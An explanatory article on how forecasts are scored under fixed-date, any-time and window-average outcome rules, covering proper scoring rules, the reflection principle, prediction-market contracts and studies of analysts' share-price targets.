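# Scoring forecasts at a fixed date or over a period

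## What is scored, and at what moment

Forecast evaluation compares predictions with what later happened and expresses the result as a number. Meteorologists, who call it verification, devised some of the methods that economists, psychologists and public forecasting websites now also use. People use these scores to decide whom to believe, and when prize money or reputation depends on a score, it also affects what forecasters are willing to predict.

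Before computing such a number, people have to decide which observation of the world counts as the outcome and which of the forecaster's predictions to compare with it. These two decisions are easy to confuse. Suppose that in January a forecaster gives a 60% chance that Bitcoin will reach $150,000 by the end of the year. In August the price touches $151,000. By November it has fallen far back and she has cut her estimate to 10%, and on 31 December the price is $90,000. Whether the event happened depends on whether the August price counts. Her score depends on that and on whether it is based on the 60%, the 10% or some blend of both. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem when they decide whether a system must pass a safety test once or keep passing it for as long as people use it.

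### Which observation of the world counts

Let X(t) be the quantity at time t. The forecaster makes her forecast at time 0, the deadline is T, and K is the level she names.

| Rule | The outcome | "At least K" comes true if |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-date rule | X(T), the value on one date named in advance | X(T) ≥ K |
| Any-time rule | M(T), the highest X(t) for 0 ≤ t ≤ T | M(T) ≥ K |
| Window average | A, the mean of X(t) over a stated stretch of time | A ≥ K |

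M(T) is the running maximum, the highest value up to time T. A forecast that something will fall to a level is scored the same way, using the lowest value instead of the highest. With n separate readings x₁ to xₙ, the window average is (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, offer both fixed-date and any-time contracts. On Kalshi, a US exchange, the *BTC* contract pays out according to a Bitcoin price index at a named time on a named date, averaged over the preceding 60 seconds. Kalshi's *BTCMINMAX* contract uses the same index, but any minute between the contract's launch and the deadline can settle it. Polymarket, a rival exchange, also offers both types. In Struct's copy of the Polymarket rules for *Bitcoin above 94k on December 22*, only the closing price of the one-minute interval at noon Eastern time counts. In its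 copy for *Will Bitcoin hit 150k by December 31*, the market settles as Yes as soon as the high in any one-minute interval before the deadline is at or above that level.

Official statistics often use averages over a period, sometimes alongside values at a fixed date. US central bank officials project the average unemployment rate over the fourth quarter, according to the notes to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Civilian Unemployment Rate, Median* (2026). Their interest-rate projections, as tabulated by the research firm Yardeni, are for the end of the year. December's figures are therefore suitable for checking the interest-rate projections but not the unemployment projections.

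Climate forecasts can apply several rules to the same quantity. *New report suggests more global temperature records ahead* (2026), from the WMO, the UN's weather agency, gives a 91% chance that at least one year in 2026–2030 will be more than 1.5°C above the 1850–1900 average, and a 75% chance that the mean of those five years will be. Neither figure shows whether the world has breached the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C level, because scientists typically assess that level over about 20 years. The year 2024 was already about 1.55°C above the 1850–1900 average.

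The 91% could not have been smaller than the 75%. The highest value in a period can never be lower than the last value or the average of any stretch inside the period, so the probability of reaching a level from below at any time is always at least as large as the probability under the other two rules. How much larger depends on how much the quantity fluctuates during the period. The fixed-date probability can be higher or lower than the window-average probability, because a late surge favours the fixed-date rule and an early one favours the window average.

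### When the rules agree

If a quantity can never fall, its highest value so far is its current value, M(T) = X(T), so the fixed-date and any-time rules give the same result. For a cumulative count such as launches, "Will the total number of launches reach 1,000 by 31 December?" and "Will the total stand at 1,000 or more on 31 December?" are the same question. The two rules also agree for events that nobody can undo. The forecasting site Metaculus uses the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can be treated as a quantity that is 0 before the landing and 1 from then on.

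The window average differs from the other measures. A count that climbs steadily from 0 to 1,000 over a year averages about 500, so a forecaster who predicted 1,000 would look badly wrong if she were scored on the average. Real counts can also fall a little, since a statistical office may revise a published total downwards, leaving the number on the final date lower than one published earlier.

Some questions about a fluctuating quantity are about its record high, which can only rise. Annual global temperature goes up and down, but the temperature of the warmest year so far never falls, so there is nothing to dispute about timing in WMO's estimate of an 86% chance that some year in 2026–2030 will be warmer than 2024. The best score any AI system has achieved on a fixed test also never falls, but the system at the top of a leaderboard can lose that position and later regain it.

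For leaderboard positions, prices and approval ratings, different rules can give different results, and sometimes the choice of rule changes the kind of question being asked. Accrue's *Will Company F have the best AI model* reposts the rules of a market on which company's model would have the highest score on a public leaderboard at noon Eastern time on 30 June 2026. A company that led all month but slipped to second place that morning would not count as the winner. Under an any-time rule, every company that had held the top place at some point in June would count as a winner. Several answers could then be right, and honest probabilities across the companies could add up to more than 100%.

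### Scoring a probability

Once the rule has fixed an outcome, the scorer needs a formula to compare it with the prediction. The oldest of the standard formulas for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. It gives a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the probability the forecaster reported and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average over many questions lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains. The logarithmic score (log score) is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Some sites flip the sign so that higher is better, but the score is otherwise the same.

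Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster cannot expect to do better by reporting anything other than what she believes. The idea goes back to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game, and John McCarthy stated it clearly in 1956. In the notation of *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), a penalty S is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, where S(P, Q) is the penalty a forecaster expects if she believes Q and reports P. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q.

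Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes an event has probability q and reports p expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, which she cannot change. The second is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p = q.

Suppose someone believes an event has an 80% chance and is deciding what probability to report. The last column shows a tempting alternative, the linear score, which is the probability given to the actual outcome.

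| Reported probability | Expected Brier penalty (lower is better) | Expected log penalty (lower is better) | Expected linear score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.170 | 0.526 | 0.620 |
| 80% | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0.680 |
| 90% | 0.170 | 0.545 | 0.740 |
| 99% | 0.196 | 0.929 | 0.794 |

She does best under the Brier and log scores by forecasting 80%, but under the linear score she does better the more she exaggerates, up to 100%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calls the linear score the naive rule and warns against it, yet *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field's theory and practice, lists it among the improper scores still in common use. The same list includes the "skill score", the percentage by which a forecaster's Brier score improves on that of a simple baseline.

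The table also shows that the two proper scores differ in how they treat near-certain forecasts. The log penalty for a wrong forecast climbs steeply as the forecast nears certainty, whereas the Brier penalty for a single question can never exceed 1. Metaculus calculates that moving from 99% to 99.9% improves a forecaster's log score by 0.009 if she is right and lowers it by 2.3 if she is wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that a forecaster who reports the true probabilities will come out ahead in the long run under any proper score, but that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is. The choice of score can therefore affect the ranking of real forecasters, since all of them are imperfect.

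A plain hit rate counts a prediction as right if the forecaster put more than 50% on what happened. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that this score is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of the threshold the probability lay. Someone who says 51% every time and someone who says 99% every time get the same hit rate on the same questions, so it can't be used to judge whether their confidence was justified.

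A proper score also doesn't help a forecaster who had a different outcome in mind from the scorer. A forecaster might share WMO's beliefs exactly but take a loosely worded question about "exceeding 1.5°C by 2030" to mean the five-year mean, and so report 75%. If the scorer counts any single year above 1.5°C, her expected Brier penalty is about 0.108. With the same beliefs, it would have been 0.082 if she had forecast the event being scored. Her expected penalty is roughly a third higher because of how she interpreted the question, not because of her climate science.

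### Scoring a single number

Many forecasts are a single number, such as a price, a temperature or a growth rate. Forecasters who give a single number need more information from the scorer. Gneiting showed this in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) with a simulated asset whose daily value is usually small and occasionally very large. He compared three forecasters over 100,000 days. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the values and predicted the expected value each day. An "optimist" always predicted 5, and a "pessimist" always predicted 0.05.

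The statistician clearly knew the most of the three and had the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had the lowest absolute error, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, and the optimist won when Gneiting measured each error as a fraction of the forecast.

This happens because each formula has its own best answer. Squared error is lowest on average for someone who reports the mean of her beliefs, and absolute error for someone who reports the median, which for this asset is less than half the mean. The statistician reported means, so she did poorly when scored by absolute error. When Gneiting let a forecaster with the same knowledge see the formula first and adapt to it, the absolute error fell to 0.86, well below the pessimist's. He concludes that whoever asks for a single number must either disclose the scoring formula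 beforehand or ask for a specific feature of the forecaster's beliefs, such as the mean or a quantile, and then use a formula that suits it. He considers it meaningless to ask for a "best prediction" and choose the formula later.

That instruction should also state the timing rule. An analyst asked for a single forecast of a share price "over the next twelve months" might give her median for the price on the last day or her median for the year's high. Her median for the high can't be lower than her median for the last day, and for a volatile share it may be much higher. If she forecasts one and her readers check the other, the score reflects the misunderstanding as much as her skill.

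### Which of the forecaster's predictions counts

Forecasters on public sites revise their predictions as news comes in, so a single question may have dozens of predictions. The scorer can score the prediction that stood at a specified time (Metaculus calls this a spot score), the last one before the question closed, or all of them, weighted by how long each stood.

The January forecaster shows how this interacts with the outcome rule. If only the price on 31 December counts, the event did not happen, so her 60% forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.36 and her November revision to 10% gets 0.01. If any moment counts, the event happened in August, so the 60% forecast gets 0.16 and the November revision is not scored because the question had already closed. (Trading in Kalshi's any-time contract likewise stops early, at the next 10:00 a.m. after the price reaches the level.) Her forecasts can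 therefore receive three different scores, even before any averaging.

Final predictions make nearly every forecaster look good, because there is often little left to predict by the last week. Metaculus's track record can be viewed at "resolve time" or at "all times". *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* prefers "all times" because it contains more information, giving the score expected at a random moment while the question was open. Averaging over time also requires a rule for days when a forecaster had no prediction standing. Metaculus assigns a score of 0 for the time before a first prediction, while Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes an average of daily Brier scores that leaves those days out.

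### Questions to ask of a track record

A claim such as "70% of our calls came true" leaves most of this open. The following questions will usually bring it out.

| Question | What turns on the answer |
|---|---|
| Did the scorer use the value on one date, the highest value in the period, or an average? | The same upward calls can never produce fewer hits under the any-time rule than under the other two. |
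| Could the quantity fall back after reaching the level? | If it could not, the fixed-date and any-time rules agree. |
| Did the forecaster know the outcome rule and the scoring formula beforehand? | Without them, a single-number forecast may answer a different question from the one the scorer marked. |
| Is the score strictly proper? | The Brier and log scores are. A linear score pays for exaggeration, and a hit rate ignores how confident the forecaster was. |
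| Which predictions entered the score? | Late predictions are easier, so a record built on them looks better. |
| What did the scorer do with days on which no prediction stood? | Leaving them out lets a forecaster skip the hard early stretch of a question. |

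## Counting an outcome on the deadline or at any time before it

An any-time forecast of a rise is at least as likely to come true as a fixed-date one. A quantity that moves randomly, with no tendency to rise or fall, is twice as likely to touch a level during a period as to end the period at or beyond it. Such a quantity follows a random walk, or Brownian motion if it moves continuously instead of in steps. Market prices behave enough like this over short periods for traders to use the result when pricing bets.

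### Why a touch is twice as likely

MIT's lecture notes *The Reflection Principle. The Distribution of the Maximum. Brownian motion with drift* (2013) give a short proof. Let B(t) be a quantity that starts at 0, a be a level above 0, and M(t) be the running maximum of B up to time t.

1. A path that ends at or above a must have touched a on the way, because it started below and moved without gaps. So the paths that end at or above a are all among the paths that touched it.
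2. Follow each path that touched a from the moment of its first touch. It now stands exactly at a, and its next movements don't depend on how it got there. It is as likely to rise as to fall, so half of these paths end at or above a.
3. Therefore P(B(t) ≥ a) = ½ P(M(t) ≥ a), or P(M(t) ≥ a) = 2 P(B(t) ≥ a).

This is the reflection principle, named for the way it pairs up paths. If a path touches a and ends above it, reflecting everything after the first touch across a gives an equally likely path that ends the same distance below. A fixed-date scorer counts only the path that ends above a as a success, and an any-time scorer counts both.

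The second step depends on starting from a moment that an observer could recognise as it happened. In MIT's example, someone can follow a rule to sell a share the first time it hits $20, but not a rule to sell it the day before that. The argument would fail if it started from the year's highest point, because nobody can identify that point until the year is over, and the path can't go any higher from there.

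### A worked example

Suppose a share costs 100 today and someone forecasts that it will reach 120 within a year. The logarithm of its price changes over the year by a random amount with a mean of zero (no drift) and a standard deviation of 0.30 (30% annual volatility). Logarithms turn percentage changes, which multiply, into steps that add up.

The log price has to rise by ln(120/100) = 0.182, or 0.61 standard deviations, so under a normal distribution the share has about a 27% chance of ending the year at or above 120. By the reflection principle, it has twice that chance, 54%, of touching 120 at some point in the year. Two forecasters who report 27% and 54% may therefore have the same view of the share price but be answering different questions. An analyst's hit rate depends heavily on which of the two events the scorer counts.

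By the same mirror argument, each path that touches 120 and ends the year at 100 or lower matches one that ends at 144 or higher, because the rise from 120 to 144 is 20%, the same as from 100 to 120. About 11% of all paths end at 144 or higher, so about 11% touch 120 and end at 100 or lower. Someone who held the share all year would therefore have no gain in roughly one in five of the paths that an any-time scorer counts as successes.

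Changing the level or the volatility changes both probabilities but not the ratio. For a level of 150, they are about 9% and 18%.

### What drift does to the ratio

If the log price tends to rise or fall, a path that has just touched the level no longer has an even chance of ending above it, so the proof breaks down. Huang, in *STAT253/317 Lecture 25*, derives the formula that replaces it. For drift μ, volatility σ and a level y above the starting point,

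P(M(t) ≥ y) = e^(2μy/σ²) Φ((−y − μt)/(σ√t)) + 1 − Φ((y − μt)/(σ√t)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Everything after the first term is the fixed-date probability. The first term is the chance of touching the level and then ending below it. The two parts are equal when μ is zero, which gives back the factor of two.

Here are the results for the same share with different drifts in its log price:

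| Drift per year | Ends at or above 120 | Touches 120 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 10% | 33% | 3.3 |
| −0.10 | 17% | 43% | 2.5 |
| 0 | 27% | 54% | 2.0 |
| +0.10 | 39% | 65% | 1.7 |
| +0.20 | 52% | 75% | 1.4 |

The ratio changes a lot, but the difference between the two probabilities stays between 23 and 27 percentage points. In this example, someone who doesn't know the drift would get a better estimate of the any-time probability by adding about 25 points to the deadline probability than by doubling it. Adding 25 points wouldn't work for a very distant level, where both probabilities are close to zero.

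"No drift" can mean either that the log price has no drift or that the expected price stays at 100. In the first case, with 30% volatility, the expected price rises to about 104.6 after a year, because a given rise in the logarithm adds more to the price than an equal fall takes away. In the second case, the log price must drift down by 0.045 a year. The share then has a 22% chance of ending the year at or above 120 and a 49% chance of touching 120 at some point during the year, a ratio of 2.2.

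Sudden jumps push the ratio the other way. A share that jumps from 115 to 130 on overnight news is already well past 120 when trading resumes, so it has a better than even chance of ending the year above that level.

### How often someone checks

The 54% figure holds only if somebody watches the price continuously. Someone who checks only at the end of each month will miss any rise above 120 that has reversed by then.

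Financial mathematicians worked on this problem because of barrier options, contracts whose payment depends on whether a price reaches a certain level. Broadie, Glasserman and Kou (1997), in *A Continuity Correction for Discrete Barrier Options*, pointed out that most pricing models assumed the price was monitored continuously, while many real contracts specified particular times for checking it. Their correction keeps the continuous formula but moves the level further from the current price. An upper level K becomes K × e^(0.5826 σ√Δt), where σ is the price's volatility and Δt is the time between checks.

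| How often someone checks | Level to use in the continuous formula | Chance of seeing 120 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously | 120.0 | 54% |
| Every trading day | 121.3 | 52% |
| Every week | 122.9 | 49% |
| Every month | 126.2 | 44% |

When a periodic check first finds the price at or above 120, the price has usually overshot 120 somewhat, because it crossed that level after the previous check. Almost Sure's *Discrete Barrier Approximations* (2023) explains that the average overshoot approaches 0.5826 times the typical movement between checks as the checks become more frequent. The correction is therefore unreliable when there are very few checks. For a single check at the end of the year, it would give 23%, when the right answer is 27%.

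Checking more often reduces the number of missed touches only slowly. When a path first reaches the level, the next check is on average half an interval away, and by then the path has about an even chance of being below the level again. Almost Sure simulated a million random paths and found that the error from periodic checking shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of checks, so halving the number of missed touches takes four times as many checks. With the corrected level, the error shrank in proportion to 1/n.

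Even if only occasional readings survive, we can estimate the chance of a touch between them. Let the log price be x at one reading and z at the next, both below the log of the level, k, with time Δt between them. The probability of a touch is then e^(−2(k − x)(k − z)/(σ²Δt)). Huang shows that drift doesn't affect this result, because the two readings already reflect it. For the share in the example, month-end prices of 115 and 116 imply a 68% chance that it touched 120 during the month, while prices of 105 and 106 imply a chance of about 1%. Month-end prices below 120 are therefore poor evidence that the price never got there if some of them came close.

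### When the readings are noisy

Measurement error can produce a crossing even if the quantity doesn't move. Suppose a politician's true approval rating is 40% all year, and each poll has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Any one poll is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of many polls will almost certainly be too high, because picking the highest favors polls with upward errors.

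The size of this bias depends on the number of readings. The formula that Cook, in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives for the expected distance between the highest and lowest of n readings is twice the expected maximum, which is therefore

n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx,

in standard deviations above the true value. Here φ is the normal density, and the integral runs over all x. Any of the n readings could be the highest, and Φ(x)^(n−1) is the probability that the other readings all fall below it. For ten readings, the answer is 1.54, according to the University of Washington's *Expected values of normal order statistics*. For larger samples, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer the approximation (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which gives about 2.50 for 100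 readings.

| Number of polls | Expected highest poll | Chance that some poll shows 44% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 2% |
| 10 | 43.1% | 21% |
| 100 | 45.0% | 90% |

The answer to "Will any poll this year show approval of 44% or more?" thus depends largely on how many polls there will be. With independent errors, each new poll is another chance of a false crossing, so the probability keeps climbing towards 100%. Checking the share price more often, by contrast, brings the chance of seeing a touch closer to 54%, the chance that the price really touched the level.

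Averaging the readings before looking for the maximum removes most of the bias. Averaging the 100 polls in ten groups of ten lowers the expected maximum from 45.0% for a single poll to about 41.0% for a group average. However, averaging may also hide a real but brief rise.

### Hit contracts and end-of-period contracts

Polymarket's "What price will Bitcoin hit in 2025?" was a group of contracts, each of which paid out if Bitcoin reached a particular price at any time in the year. Nordahl, Ihrfelt and Hultgren (2026), in *What price will Bitcoin hit in 2025?*, report that Bitcoin fell to $80,000 on 28 February and reached $110,000 on 21 May, so the market paid out on both a fall and a rise. Bitcoin then stayed below $100,000 from 26 November to 26 December, so a contract that paid only if it was above $110,000 on 26 December would have paid nothing.

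Nordahl and colleagues restate the reflection principle as a trade. One person buys a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin touches a given level at any time during a period. Another buys two contracts that each pay $1 if Bitcoin ends the period at or above that level. If Bitcoin never touches the level, both people get nothing. If it does, the first person receives $1, and the second can sell the two contracts for about 50 cents each, because each now has about an even chance of paying. The two purchases should therefore cost the same.

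Nordahl and colleagues tested this by doubling the end-of-period values implied by Bitcoin options on the exchange Deribit and comparing the results with Polymarket's hit prices over the month to 26 December. The average difference was 4.1 cents per $1 contract for the $100,000 level and 3.4 cents for $95,000. Without the last six days, when a mismatch between the contracts' expiry dates distorted the calculation, the differences were 2.3 and 1.6 cents. Traders evidently valued reaching a level at any time at about twice as much as finishing above it, in line with the reflection principle. The test can't show that either price was an accurate probability. The method also ignores drift, so they advise against using it more than two weeks ahead.

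They also simulated Bitcoin's price in daily steps, although the price in a single minute can settle the contracts. If the price has a 20% chance of touching a level within 30 days, someone who checks once a day has only about a 16.5% chance of seeing it happen. Without jumps, the simulation gave values that were on average 1.8 cents below Polymarket's price for $100,000 and 2.8 cents below for $95,000. Daily checking alone may explain shortfalls of that size, but not the shortfalls of 6 to 21 cents in their year-long comparisons, most of which disappeared when they added jumps.

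End-of-period contracts are easier to compare with options, since an ordinary option also depends on the price at expiry. Portnaya (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?*, compared Polymarket's 2023 contract "BTC above $27,000 at end of September?" with a matching option on the exchange Binance. Over 214 hourly observations, the Polymarket price averaged 40.4 cents and the option-implied value 34.8 cents. The option-implied value is "risk-neutral", meaning that it includes whatever investors will pay to avoid or take on risk, so it is not a pure estimate of how likely the event was. Options on Deribit gave a gap of 12.5 points for the same contract, more than twice the gap with Binance. The study included only three Bitcoin contracts, which makes it hard to judge how common such gaps are.

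A fixed-date price is therefore a rough guide to a probability, and here it may have been several points too high. Confusing the two types of contract would cause a much larger error, because whenever Bitcoin was below $27,000, a hit contract for that level would have been worth roughly twice as much as the end-of-September contract.

### Choosing between the rules

The choice should follow from what the person using the forecast will do with it.

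1. **Find out when the user acts.** A company that has to buy dollars on 1 June needs to know the exchange rate on 1 June. A favourable rate in April is no use to it unless it can buy early, so the fixed-date rule fits.
2. **Ask whether a later reversal would undo the effect.** A river that tops a flood wall for an hour still floods the houses behind it. A lender may sell a borrower's collateral the first time its value drops below an agreed level, even if the price recovers the next morning. The any-time rule suits both cases because one crossing does the harm or triggers the action.
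3. **Match the checking to the event.** For the flood wall, one reading a day at noon could miss the flood. If the lender looks only at closing prices, though, a forecast based on every trade during the day will overstate the borrower's risk.
4. **Decide how to deal with bad readings.** Under the any-time rule, one faulty reading can settle a question wrongly at any point in the period. The fixed-date rule gives errors only one chance, but everything then rests on one reading, which also gives traders a reason to manipulate it. Averaging over a short interval helps in both cases. For its any-time Bitcoin contract, Kalshi averages the index values and ignores the highest and lowest fifth, so a momentary spike should not be enough.
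5. **Ask for both probabilities if users differ.** A long-term shareholder and a trader with a standing order to sell at 120 need different numbers. For a price with little drift, an any-time figure far from double the fixed-date figure suggests that the forecaster has misread one of the questions.

If the harm builds up over time, as with air pollution, neither rule fits well and a window average is usually better.

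### Wording that mixes them up

Short titles cause much of the confusion. Readers tend to take "reach $150,000 by 31 December" as an any-time question and "be at $150,000 or more on 31 December" as a fixed-date one, but many titles fall between the two. Struct's *Will Bitcoin reach $71,000 on March 9?* reposts the rules of a Polymarket contract whose title names a single date, but the price in any minute of that day could settle it. Polymarket's "above" contracts use only the noon price, so if Bitcoin reached $71,000 in the morning and was lower at noon, the first contract would resolve Yes and an "above" contract could resolve No.

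| Wording | Problem | Clearer version |
|---|---|---|
| "Will it be above K by 31 December?" | "Be above" suggests a state on the date, and "by" suggests any moment before it. | "Will it be above K at noon on 31 December?" or "Will it exceed K at any time before the end of 31 December?" |
| "Above K by [date] at [time]", as in Kalshi's payout rule | The named time looks like the moment that counts, but it is only the deadline. | "Above K in any minute between launch and [time] on [date]" |
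| "Will it reach K in 2026?" | The title doesn't give the time from which readings count. Struct's copy of a Polymarket contract on Bitcoin reaching $150,000 by the end of 2026 starts the count on 24 November 2025. | Give the start as well as the deadline. |
| "Will the price hit K?" | The price could be the highest trade in a minute, the last trade or an average. | Name the source and the type of price. |
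| "Above K" and "at least K" | They differ if the price is exactly K. Struct's copies of the rules show that Polymarket requires a price higher than K in its noon contracts but accepts K itself in its hit contracts. | Say what happens if the price equals K. |
| "Will it stay above K until 31 December?" | A reader may check only the last day, but a single dip below K makes the answer No. | "Will every reading from now to 31 December be above K?" |

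The last of these errors can be as serious as confusing "reach" with "be at". In the worked example, the share has a 73% chance of ending the year above 83.33 but only a 46% chance of staying above it all year. That level is as far below 100 in percentage terms as 100 is below 120.

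## Share-price targets scored both ways

Analysts at banks and brokers publish target prices, which forecast a share's price, usually twelve months ahead. Databases hold hundreds of thousands of these targets, along with the share prices that followed, so researchers can score the same forecasts under both the fixed-date rule and the any-time rule.

Bradshaw, Brown and Huang (2013), in *Do sell-side analysts exhibit differential target price forecasting ability?*, scored targets from 2000 to 2009 both ways. Hashim and Strong, in *Do formal risk assessments improve analysts' target price accuracy?*, put the sample at 492,647 targets for US shares. Share prices met 38% of the targets at the end of the twelve months and 64% at some time during that period. A broker with this record could therefore report either figure as its success rate.

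The any-time figure is 1.7 times the fixed-date figure, somewhat less than the factor of two for a random walk with no drift. This comparison does not come from the study. For about 41% of the targets that were reached, the price was short of the target again at the end of the year. Rising prices or sudden jumps on company news could explain the lower ratio. The two percentages are very close to the 39% and 65% in the earlier example of a share with an upward drift of 0.10 a year. That is partly luck, since the sample mixes high and low targets on calm and volatile shares.

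The targets' average absolute error was 45%, and the returns they implied exceeded actual returns by an average of 15%. Bradshaw and colleagues also found that analysts who had done well went on doing well, but the effect was too small to matter much economically. Share prices didn't react more strongly to new targets from analysts with good recent records, which suggests that investors already knew those records were a weak guide to future accuracy.

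### Two analysts with the same target

Suppose two analysts each set a twelve-month target of 115 for different shares that both cost 100. The first share climbs to 118 and then falls to 95 by the end of the year. The second climbs to 112 and ends there.

| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price | 118 | 112 |
| Final price | 95 | 112 |
| Any-time rule | Hit | Miss |
| Fixed-date rule | Miss | Miss |
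| Error at the end, as a share of the starting price | 20% | 3% |
| Return from holding all year | −5% | +12% |
| Return with a standing order to sell at 115 | +15% | +12% |

The first analyst scores better under the any-time rule, while the second has the smaller end-of-period error. Their fixed-date hit rates are the same, because that measure counts a miss by 3 the same as a miss by 20.

The last two rows show how the choice of analyst would have affected two kinds of investor. One who bought and held would have done much better following the second analyst. A trader with a standing order to sell at 115 would have done slightly better following the first, but would have relied entirely on the order to get out before the price fell.

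### Which analysts look skilled

The same disagreement shows up in real data. In *Target Price Accuracy*, Bilinski, Lyssimachou and Walker studied 585,718 targets that 12,792 analysts issued between January 2002 and July 2009 for companies in 16 countries. Slightly more than half the targets were for US companies. The researchers recorded whether the share price reached each target at any time in the following twelve months. They also measured the distance between the target and the price at the end of that period, as a percentage of the price on the day the analyst issued the target.

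Share prices hit 59.1% of the targets at some point during the forecast period, and the average error at the end of it was 44.7%, according to the draft of Bilinski and colleagues' study in Lancaster University's repository. In their draft for the European Financial Management Association's 2012 meeting, the figures are 55.9% and 47.7%.

Bilinski and colleagues then estimated how each measure varied with each characteristic of the analyst, company and country, holding the other characteristics constant. Several characteristics were associated with better results on one measure but not the other.

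| Characteristic | Any-time hits | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst has followed the company for longer | No effect | Smaller |
| Analyst follows more companies | More | Smaller |
| Analyst works for a larger broker | More | No clear effect |
| Company is larger | Fewer | Smaller |
| More analysts follow the company | More | Larger |
| Share price is more volatile | More | Larger |

The first row matters most for rankings, because experience with a company made analysts' targets more accurate at the end of the year but no more likely to be reached during it. An employer who judged analysts by whether their targets were reached at any time in the year would therefore see no benefit from experience, while one who judged them by year-end error would see a small benefit. Even the strongest analyst characteristic for reducing error, the number of companies followed, had a standardised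 effect of only about 2%.

This may be because the two measures respond differently when analysts correct their mistakes. If a share peaks at 130 and ends the year at 128, an experienced analyst who raises her target from 110 to 125 cuts her error from 18 to 3, but both targets count as hits. Lowering a target that was much too high can turn a miss into a hit, but the new target may still be too high for the share to reach. Much of what an analyst learns may therefore not improve her hit rate.

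Bilinski and colleagues also found that analysts with better past records issued more accurate targets later, which they present as evidence of lasting skill. Bradshaw and colleagues detected some persistence too, but interpreted it less favourably. The two groups disagree mainly about whether it is large enough to be useful.

### What the analysts meant

The fair way to score analysts depends on whether they mean their targets for the end of the year or for any time in it. To find out, Bilinski and colleagues wrote to the support team at IBES, the Thomson Reuters database that supplied the targets for their study, and to Daniel Reingold, a former leading analyst at Credit Suisse First Boston. Both confirmed that a target is the price at which the analyst expects the share to trade at the end of the period, usually twelve months.

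By contrast, Bonini, Zanetti and colleagues (2010) write in *Target Price Accuracy in Equity Research* that people generally assume a target to be a prediction for some time within the period, and that scoring only the final price would give flawed results. But they considered a yes-or-no hit too crude, so instead of adopting the any-time rule they built a four-part measure that covers the price at the end and at any moment before it, and compared the results with the return on each share. They applied it to 10,939 reports on 98 Italian companies from 2000 to 2006, when Italian rules required brokers to publish their research. They describe forecasting accuracy as very limited, with errors of up to 36.6%.

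The evidence for the fixed-date reading is better because it comes from people who collected or issued targets, whereas Bonini and colleagues only state what people generally assume. But one database and one former analyst aren't enough to establish what every broker means. If a report gives a "12-month target" without explaining it further, the natural test is the price after twelve months. The any-time hit rate is still worth publishing beside that result, under its own label.

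Researchers have confused the two scoring methods. An earlier study by Asquith and colleagues found that 54.3% of targets from leading US analysts in 1997–1999 were accurate. Bonini and colleagues describe this as a test of the price at the end of the period, while Hashim and Strong describe it as a test of the price at any time during the period. Bilinski and colleagues write that prices achieved the targets "by the end" of the period, which could mean either. The any-time reading is more plausible because the targets were on average 32.9% above the current price, and it would have taken an extraordinary year for more than half of the shares to finish that high.

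Hashim and Strong list that 54.3% with accuracy figures of 56.5% for Germany, 33.1% for Italy and 64% for the United States, but they state the scoring rule only for the 54.3%. The figures cannot be used to rank the countries because they come from different tests. The US figure is the any-time result from Bradshaw and colleagues. Their fixed-date result is 38%, much closer to the Italian figure.

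An analyst may replace a target after three months, so Bilinski and colleagues repeated their tests with the scoring period ending at the revision. The shorter period lowered the any-time hit rate from 59.1% to 43.4%, because prices had less time to reach the targets. But it improved the average error, from 44.7% to 35.5%, because prices also had less time to move away from the targets.

### Easy targets and volatile shares

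An analyst who cared only about any-time hits would set every target just above the current price. For a share with 30% annual volatility and no drift in its log price, a target of 101 has a 97% chance of success over a year. The formula from the earlier section gives the following chances for other targets on a share that costs 100, assuming that someone watches the price continuously:

| Target | 20% volatility | 30% volatility | 50% volatility |
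|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 81% | 87% | 92% |
| 110 | 63% | 75% | 85% |
| 120 | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| 150 | 4% | 18% | 42% |

None of these numbers reflects skill. Someone who always set a target 20% above the current price would see it reached during the year for 36% of the calm shares and 72% of the volatile ones. Her average error at the end of the year would also rise, from about 23% of the starting price to about 46%. Bilinski and colleagues also found more hits and larger errors for volatile shares.

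Analysts can also appear more skilled because they set less ambitious targets. Bilinski and colleagues cite an earlier US study, covering 1997–2002, in which targets averaged 30.9% above the current price and prices reached 45% of them at some time. In their own US data, targets averaged only 19.7% above the current price, and prices reached 54.7% of them. For the share with 30% volatility, lowering the target from 30.9% to 19.7% above the current price would raise the chance of a hit from 37% to 55%. The less ambitious targets could therefore account for the whole improvement, although market conditions also differed. Bilinski and colleagues suggest that analysts may have become more cautious because of 2002 US rules restricting conflicts of interest in research.

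Analysts show little sign of setting easy targets to improve their hit rates. Their targets are usually too optimistic, and according to the earlier US study, the accuracy of those targets did not affect analysts' pay or careers. The risk would be greater if an employer or a ranking site began to reward any-time hits, because lowering a target is much easier than learning to predict prices.

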